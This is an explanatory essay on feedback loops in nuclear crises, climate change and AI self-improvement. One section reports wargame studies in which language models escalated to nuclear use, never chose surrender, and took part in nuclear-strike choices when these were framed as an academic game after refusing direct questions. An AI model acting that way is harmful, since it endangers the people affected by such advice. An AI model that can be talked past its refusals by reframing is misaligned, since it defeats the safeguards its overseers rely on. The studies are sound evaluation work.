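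Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when the system reported one American missile and then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were terrible, so his superiors had reason to believe an attack was real. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new satellites. It was a good decision, though he later admitted that he had been far from sure. He had no authority to launch anything, and the radars would have given his superiors another check. The case supports human judgement, with some help from luck, but it doesn't show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

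In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had warned Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. Within minutes, the Russians saw that the rocket was heading away from them. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came near to ordering a launch. The Cold War was over and he had little reason to expect an attack, so the alarm was less likely to escalate. Leaders had worked to improve relations, and that probably helped as much as the radar tracking did.

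In 1979, 1983 and 1995, the supposed attacker did nothing in response to the alarm, so the reciprocal loop that Schelling described could not start. Both sides were frightened and reacting to each other only in 1962. The later cases are evidence about how people handle a single false alarm. A false alarm during a crisis like the one over Cuba would be the most dangerous combination.

Surviving these four incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all four would have been about 66 percent. Even at 30 percent each, it would have been 24 percent, so survival would not have been very surprising. Historians can also study the record only because none of the incidents led to a war that destroyed it.

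### What governments have done, and stopped doing

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the 1986 peak and now has about 12,000, including more than 2,000 retired ones awaiting dismantling. This is strong evidence for the human-choice account, because nothing about the technology forced governments to build the weapons during a long arms race or to dismantle most of them later through treaties and unilateral decisions.

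They have limited testing too. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the outcry over Castle Bravo helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed its members to test only underground. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force, but only North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998. According to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), the United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies.

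The reductions do less to prevent a sudden war than one might expect from the totals. The United States and Russia each still have roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). By Schelling's reasoning, a small, vulnerable force may even be more dangerous than a large, safe one, because a surprise attack is more likely to destroy it. Having fewer warheads limits the damage a war could do, but does not necessarily give leaders more time to decide whether to start one.

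New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not commit himself, and he wanted any new treaty to include China. China refused because its arsenal is much smaller, though Fox News cites a projection that it will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Russia wanted to include Britain and France.

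On the day the treaty expired, American and Russian officials agreed to restore the high-level military contact they had suspended in 2021. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a new deal. That period would have ended in August. At the end of September, the Kremlin complained that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

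A new arms race would be a positive feedback loop, in which each government builds weapons because its rivals do. New missiles and warheads need budgets, factories and years of work, so the race would be slow and governments would have many chances to stop it. But each government now wants the others to accept limits first, which is the kind of failure the human-choice account describes.

### Language models in simulated crises

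Governments are also exploring language models for military analysis, which could shape what a leader hears in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested models in wargames between invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In a separate wargame between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

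In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 two-player games with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

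At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. The accidents mattered because earlier choices had already brought the conflict so close to that point.

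Time pressure may have mattered too. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The games had winners and losers, and no people played them for comparison, so these rates are very weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

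*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, had less alarming results. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the wording and the country they were advising, and ran each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended either using or threatening to use them in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

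The two studies' rates differ partly because Payne counts whole games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average and so gave a model many chances to escalate. A 2 percent chance on each of 16 turns adds up to about 28 percent over a game. That is still far below 64 to 86 percent, so the contest itself, the scenarios or the choice of models must have made a large difference.

The answers in the larger study were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Their test was multiple choice and in English, had no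 human answers for comparison, and did not let models ask for more information, which an adviser should often do first.

Language can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine-round history between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language for the final decision. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the question was a move in an academic game, so a refusal in one setting is poor evidence of what a model will recommend in another.

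No government has announced plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has promised in some form to keep the decision in human hands. These promises cover the final order, but a model could still help to interpret a warning or draft the list of options. A leader with less than ten minutes to decide would have little time to check whether the model would give different advice if run again.

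## Could the climate run away?

Governments have had decades, rather than minutes, to decide what to do about climate change. The fear is that the warming people cause could set off further warming that no longer depends on what they do. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas traps heat, and that heat changes the planet in ways that trap more heat. Scientists have measured these feedbacks well enough to estimate their reproduction number.

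### How much the feedbacks add

The main brake on warming is a negative feedback called the Planck response, in which a hotter planet radiates more heat to space. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated the strength of this response and of the feedbacks that work against it. According to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, this response makes the Earth lose another 3.22 watts per square metre (W/m²) for each degree of warming.

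Water vapour offsets more of this heat loss than anything else, because it is a greenhouse gas and warmer air holds more of it. This effect is partly cancelled in the tropics, where the upper air warms more than the surface and radiates the extra heat away. Melting snow and sea ice also add to the warming by exposing darker ground and water, which absorb sunlight that the snow and ice would have reflected.

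Clouds are harder to assess because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. As the world warms, the tops of high clouds rise and stay about as cold as before, so they radiate about as much heat as before even though the surface is hotter. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans shrink and let in more sunlight. Forster and colleagues conclude that changes in clouds probably add to warming overall, with less than a 10 percent chance that they reduce it.

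Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.93 W/m², and the planet warms until it radiates that much more. With the Planck response alone, it would radiate 3.22 W/m² more for each degree of warming, so it would warm by about 1.2°C. Each positive feedback reduces the extra heat the planet loses per degree of warming, so it has to warm further to restore the balance.

| Feedbacks included | Extra heat lost per degree (W/m²) | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
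|---|---|---|
| Planck response only | 3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Plus water vapour and the upper-air effect (1.30) | 1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Plus snow and ice (0.35) | 1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Plus clouds (0.42) | 1.15 | 3.4°C |
| Plus vegetation and air chemistry (−0.01) | 1.16 | 3.4°C |

The feedbacks strengthen one another. Clouds would add only about 0.2°C to the Planck response if they were the only feedback, but they add 0.9°C when the others are also operating. This is why uncertainty about clouds matters so much.

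The positive feedbacks total 2.06 W/m² per degree, which is 64 percent of the Planck response, so the reproduction number f is 0.64. The first 1.22°C of warming causes another 0.78°C, which causes another 0.50°C, and so on, for a total of 3.4°C. For the climate to run away, the positive feedbacks would have to be 56 percent stronger, enough to cancel the Planck response. At the high-warming end of the range that Forster and colleagues consider very likely, the planet still loses an extra 0.51 W/m² for each degree of warming. That gives an f of 0.84 and a terrible but finite warming of 7.7°C.

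Temperature records and evidence from past climates make such a high figure unlikely. From the combined evidence, Forster and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, although they cannot rule out more than 5°C. They also expect f to rise as the planet warms because the water vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen, even though the ice feedback weakens as less snow and ice remains to melt.

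These figures leave out carbon that the warming releases, because the calculation fixes carbon dioxide at twice its original level. Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, holds considerably more carbon than the atmosphere, and microbes turn some of that carbon into carbon dioxide and methane when the ground thaws. The IPCC estimates this effect separately because most of its carbon-cycle models omit it. Its central estimate is that thawing permafrost will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion.

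Each degree of warming would thaw enough permafrost to release 18 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, which makes 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would add roughly 0.03°C, by the United Nations rule of thumb that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.1°C. The thaw would continue for centuries after that, but its addition to f is small and slow.

### The runaway greenhouse

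Strictly, a runaway greenhouse is warming that continues until the oceans have evaporated. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that it happens when the Planck response stops working, and that it is more than a fast version of the water vapour feedback.

Heat escapes to space from the level of the atmosphere where the air above is thin enough to let it through. On a very hot planet with an atmosphere of thick steam, this level is high up, and its temperature barely depends on the temperature at the ground. Further warming evaporates more ocean and adds steam at the bottom, but the planet radiates no more heat than before. If it absorbs more energy from sunlight than it can radiate, it keeps warming until the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvin (over 1,100°C) and glows at wavelengths that steam does not block. Venus probably went through this, and Goldblatt and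 Watson expect the Earth to do the same in around 2 billion years, as the Sun brightens.

The Earth now absorbs and radiates about 239 W/m², and Goldblatt and Watson cite calculations that the most it can radiate is 290 or 310 W/m². In a three-dimensional climate model described in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), the climate ran away only when the sunlight reaching the planet rose by 10 percent, from 341 to 375 W/m². The threshold was lower in simpler models, partly because they lacked the dry regions of the atmosphere through which heat escapes more easily.

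In 2012 Goldblatt and Watson thought it unlikely that adding carbon dioxide to the air could cause a full runaway, even in principle. A year later Goldblatt told National Geographic that he had been wrong. New calculations showed that steam absorbs more sunlight and releases less heat than he had assumed, so a steam atmosphere could sustain itself under today's Sun. He told Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* that reaching that state would take about 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, when the air held about 400. According to UPI (2013), he considered a runaway very unlikely even if people burned all the planet's coal, oil and gas.

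The climate scientist James Hansen changed his mind in the other direction. In 2009 he called the "Venus syndrome" a "dead certainty" if people burned all the conventional fossil fuels, tar sands and tar shale. His paper *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) reports simulations in which no plausible human emissions caused a full runaway. It still treats a milder version, much hotter than today but with the oceans in place, as conceivable. Goldblatt and Watson cannot rule that out either, because scientists poorly understand clouds in hot, steamy air.

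Earth's history is also reassuring. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed an already hot planet by around 5°C, and it later cooled again. Even a full runaway would be slow. Evaporating the oceans takes about 6 trillion joules per square metre of the planet's surface, and an energy surplus of 50 W/m², more than ten times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would take roughly 4,000 years to supply that. Nobody could reverse this most extreme feedback in climate science, but it would be too slow to meet the Feedback account's test of speed.

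### After emissions stop

A more practical test is whether the planet would keep warming if people stopped adding carbon dioxide. In 2020, MacDougall and colleagues compared simulations from 18 climate models in which emissions ended abruptly after a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the average temperature across the models was 0.07°C lower than when emissions stopped. Individual results ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming.

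The oceans are still catching up with the heat already trapped, which would warm the surface further, but oceans and plants also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect enough to roughly cancel that warming. Forster and colleagues likewise conclude that net zero carbon dioxide emissions, with people removing as much as they emit, would generally be enough to prevent further human-caused warming if the effect of other pollutants also declined. Those pollutants include particles from burning fuel, which reflect sunlight and cool the planet by about 0.5°C.

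These results are good evidence that people still control the global temperature, since a process with a reproduction number above 1 would continue without them. But the temperature would level off rather than fall. The models' projections also differ more over longer periods, and many of them leave out the slow loss of ice sheets and permafrost.

### Tipping points

Parts of the climate can change irreversibly even if the global temperature never runs away. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such tipping points and estimated how much warming since pre-industrial times would trigger each one. The table gives their central estimates, with ranges in brackets.

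| | Threshold | Time the change takes | Confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | About 10 years | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | High |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | High |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | Low |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | Low |

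The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, so warming is within the range for the reefs and both ice sheets.

**Coral reefs.** When the water gets too hot, corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often starve. Between January 2023 and spring 2025, heat severe enough to cause bleaching affected about 84 percent of the world's reef area. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by an international group led from the University of Exeter, lowered the threshold for reefs to 1.2°C of warming and concluded that they were already passing it. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are declining but thinks some could adapt and survive at 2°C. United Nations figures in Dawn put losses at 70 percent or more at 1.5°C and 99 percent at 2°C. Losing the reefs would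 greatly harm fisheries and coasts but barely affect the global temperature.

**Ice sheets.** Greenland's ice melts faster as its surface sinks into warmer air. Much of West Antarctica rests on rock below sea level that slopes down inland, so the retreating edge exposes thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. Stokes and colleagues argued in 2025 that even 1.5°C of warming is too much for the ice sheets and that a safe limit is probably nearer 1°C. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, and West Antarctica enough to raise it several more.

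Forster and colleagues find that meltwater from the ice sheets is likely to slow warming a little for some centuries by altering ocean currents, but that the loss of reflective ice adds to warming only over thousands of years. They estimate that melting all the ice in Antarctica would take 7 to 13°C of warming.

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salty northern water, so less of it sinks. The weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. A collapse would cool north-western Europe sharply and shift the tropical rains.

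In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme levels of greenhouse gas or fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never collapsed, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water up. Drijfhout and colleagues, also in 2025, looked at simulations that ran past 2100 and found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 percent of runs with high emissions, 37 percent with moderate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. Both findings can hold because a shallow remnant of the current can survive after the deep sinking in the north has stopped, though Europe would still lose most of the heat the current brings.

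The Amazon rainforest makes part of its own rain, because its trees return water to the air and the wind carries it to other trees. Drought, fire and clearing break this loop. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* suggests that widespread dieback could begin at only 1.5 to 2°C of warming once deforestation is included. People therefore influence this threshold directly, and a government that stops the clearing can make the forest safer without waiting for other countries to cut emissions.

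### The hothouse Earth argument

In *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene* (2018), Steffen and colleagues proposed that these separate changes could add up to runaway global warming. They suggested that a threshold might lie at around 2°C of warming. Beyond it, melting ice, dying forests and thawing ground could trigger one another and create a "Hothouse Earth" 4 or 5°C warmer than in preindustrial times, even if people cut their emissions.

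The paper's estimates are much milder than its conclusion. For a world at 2°C, it estimates the extra warming by 2100 from five carbon feedbacks: 0.25°C from weaker absorption by land and sea, 0.09°C from permafrost, 0.06°C from northern forests, 0.05°C from the Amazon and 0.02°C from ocean bacteria. These total 0.47°C, or about 0.24°C for each degree of warming. If this extra warming set off further feedbacks at the same rate, warming would level off at about 2.6°C. Standard projections already include much of the warming from weaker land and sea absorption.

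The hothouse scenario therefore depends on effects after 2100, or on one tipping point setting off another, and the paper contains no simulation of either. In a 2023 review, Wang and colleagues found that most of the proposed tipping elements were unlikely to change abruptly within a few years, and that some might respond in proportion to the warming. About 125,000 years ago, the Earth was somewhat warmer than in pre-industrial times and sea level rose several metres, but the climate did not run away.

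Ripple and colleagues renewed the warning in 2026, in *The Risk of a Hothouse Earth Trajectory*. They argue that several parts of the climate seem closer to tipping than scientists used to think, and that not knowing where a global threshold lies is a reason to cut emissions sooner. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that such a threshold exists. Models in which warming stops at net zero don't fully rebut their argument either, because they often omit the ice and permafrost on which it relies. There is very little evidence for a runaway this century, but a slow drift to a hotter state over many centuries is harder to rule out.

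### What people still decide

The growth that drove climate change was economic. Bess writes that world energy use rose as much between 2000 and 2010 as in the fifty years from 1910 to 1960, and that only the total supply of fossil fuels limited this exponential rise. Events since then suggest other limits. The world was heading for about 4°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and it is now heading for less than 3°C even though fossil fuels haven't run out.

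The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest projections in October 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives these figures:

| What governments do | Warming |
|---|---|
| Keep current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and rising |
| Carry out their current pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Make the fastest cuts that UNEP assessed | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then an even chance of 1.5°C or less by 2100 |

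According to Carrier Management (2026), an earlier UNEP report, from September, estimated that current policies would lead to roughly 2.6°C of warming, so the first row could easily be off by a few tenths of a degree. The uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds is even larger.

The gap between the rows is strong evidence for the Human-choice account, but governments have not so far chosen the lower paths. The fastest path requires emissions to fall 45 percent from 2025 levels by 2035, and current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as the year before. Decisions can also make the outlook worse. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) gives 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges that stood a year earlier. Daily Sabah reports that the figure has since risen, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and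 partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions.

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently, and nobody knows whether they can do it on that scale.

The time spent above a threshold also matters. An ice sheet responds so slowly that it may survive a brief overshoot, whereas a reef can die in a single hot season. Möller and colleagues estimated in 2024 that current policies would carry a 45 percent risk of tipping at least one of four systems (the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon) by 2300, even if warming later fell back to 1.5°C. People alive in 2300 would have had no say in those emissions, and although they could choose how to move their coastal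 cities, they probably couldn't stop the sea from rising.

The sudden dangers in climate change are therefore mostly regional. Heat can kill a reef within months, fire and drought can destroy large areas of forest within years, and the Atlantic circulation could fail over a few decades, which would leave farming and infrastructure little time to adapt. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not sudden, and governments could commit the world to it long before the worst flooding begins. Human choices can still determine the peak global temperature, but they can no longer prevent some of the damage on the way there. Debra Roberts, a co-author of UNEP's September report, told Health Policy Watch that returning to 1.5°C would not bring back the same world.

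## Could AI progress run away?

Climate feedbacks amplify warming but don't make it run away, because their reproduction number is about 0.64, which is below 1. AI research also has a feedback loop, since people now use AI systems to build the next ones. Nobody has measured that loop well enough to say whether its reproduction number will stay below 1.

### Good's argument

Computer scientists have discussed runaway AI progress since at least 1951, when Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

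"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's argument shows that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better or how long it would take. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would soon level off, as in any feedback with a reproduction number below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection, that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of something it needs.

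Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious claim in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they think the preliminary evidence shows that one is possible. The group of more than 20 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

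### How the loop would work

AI can improve through better chips or better software. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software and treat the number of chips as roughly fixed. The feedback loop has three steps.

1. AI systems do research that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.
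2. Their discoveries make AI more capable, or cheaper to run, so the same chips can support a larger and better research workforce.
3. That workforce makes further discoveries sooner, and the loop repeats.

AI could supply an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If this figure is off by a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do this work at the leading companies.

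This calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its chips to run it. It also treats a token as a unit of research, which is very generous, because 20 million researchers with the same mediocre idea would achieve little. But even a workforce a hundred times smaller would be far larger than any company's present research staff.

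### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. More researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists combine these effects into a number called the returns to research effort, r. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles.

In the usual model, software quality A grows at the rate

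dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the effective workforce, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

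Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If full automation began at that pace and β were 1, the results would be as follows.

| r | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
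| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 0.8, progress continues, but each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. When r is 1.2, each takes about 13 percent less time. The table leaves out any sudden jump in the workforce when full automation arrives. Such a jump could make the first few doublings much faster, so progress could be very rapid for a short time even if r is below 1.

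Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they compared growth in the number of people who had published papers with growth in training efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

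Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with those values, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation. If r were 1.2 and β were 1, reaching that speed would take more than two and a half years.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Computing power was growing quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. The estimate of r could also be too low, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data than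 most people realise. An r above 1 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak.

Taken literally, the equation with an r of 1.2 also implies infinitely many doublings within three years. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this happens because, in the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly. A real feedback loop takes time, and as long as that time has some minimum, progress can keep accelerating but cannot become infinite by a fixed date. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster steady rate, and then level off near some limit.

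That limit could be a long way off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could still become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient. These are guesses, but with that much room for improvement, a runaway could matter even though it is certain to end. At an r of 1.2, a millionfold gain would take about 33 months, compared with seven and a half years at today's pace.

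### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns have slowed nearly every other field. Computer chips, farming and drug development have all needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI differs from these fields because better AI would itself produce more AI researchers. The estimates of r are meant to show whether this effect is large enough to offset diminishing returns, so the objection is only as strong as the case for an r below 1.

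A shortage of computing power is a more serious obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a software explosion would leave the number of chips almost unchanged. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Millions of automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips.

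Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated an elasticity of substitution from how the companies changed their mix of people and chips as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace missing chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress.

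Their estimate of the elasticity depended on the model. It was 2.58 when they counted all research computing power equally, and −0.10 when they counted only how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

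Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-zero result badly wrong.

AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments if they chose them better or learned to predict their results from small ones. And a shortage of chips may slow an explosion without preventing it. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which chips limit researchers' progress, with an elasticity of about 0.83 (a measure of how easily researchers can substitute for chips). Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software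 progress about 30 times as fast. If the true elasticity is close to zero, progress would barely accelerate.

Data could also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress, and people may have little to teach a system that is already better than they are. Companies have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can verify. This method suits much AI research because a program can test whether a change makes training faster. It suits biology much less because experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

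Shortages of data may therefore limit what kind of explosion is possible. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad abilities, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could improve its own code quickly and still be a mediocre biologist or manager. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that gives it broad abilities too.

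Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people still had to do the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, research could become at most ten times as fast. If people kept 20 percent, the limit would be five times. Software efficiency has a similar limit. If AI can improve only the part of a program that uses half the computing power, the whole program can become at most twice as efficient. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *State of play of AI progress* that AI will get better at many tasks but the software industry will still face largely the same constraints.

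The best reply to the claim that human bottlenecks will limit AI progress is that the human share of the work may keep shrinking. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that these bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This result shows only that an explosion is possible in principle. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and the last few percent may be much harder than the rest.

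Finally, some steps take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At one training run every three months, software could improve ten times as fast as it does now only if each new model were about 100 times as efficient as the last, a huge leap to repeat four times a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could progressively shorten them. Companies can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Both points are true, but nobody knows how far either can go. I expect this delay to matter most in the early stages, when people have the best chance of responding.

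### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

The returns to research effort describe a future in which AI does all the research. Burtsev asks what happens before then, while people and AI work together. His reproduction number for AI research is

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder research becomes in the meantime. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 4 percent, half of it survives, and research gets 2.5 percent harder. R is then 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.025, or 0.8. If the company learned to carry three quarters of the gain into its next system, R would rise to 1.2. The AI would be no cleverer than before, so testing its abilities would not show that the company had crossed the threshold.

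Burtsev ran the model with feedback of different strengths. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means broad competence across many kinds of work, and superintelligence means much higher performance on the same tasks.

| Feedback strength (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
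| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

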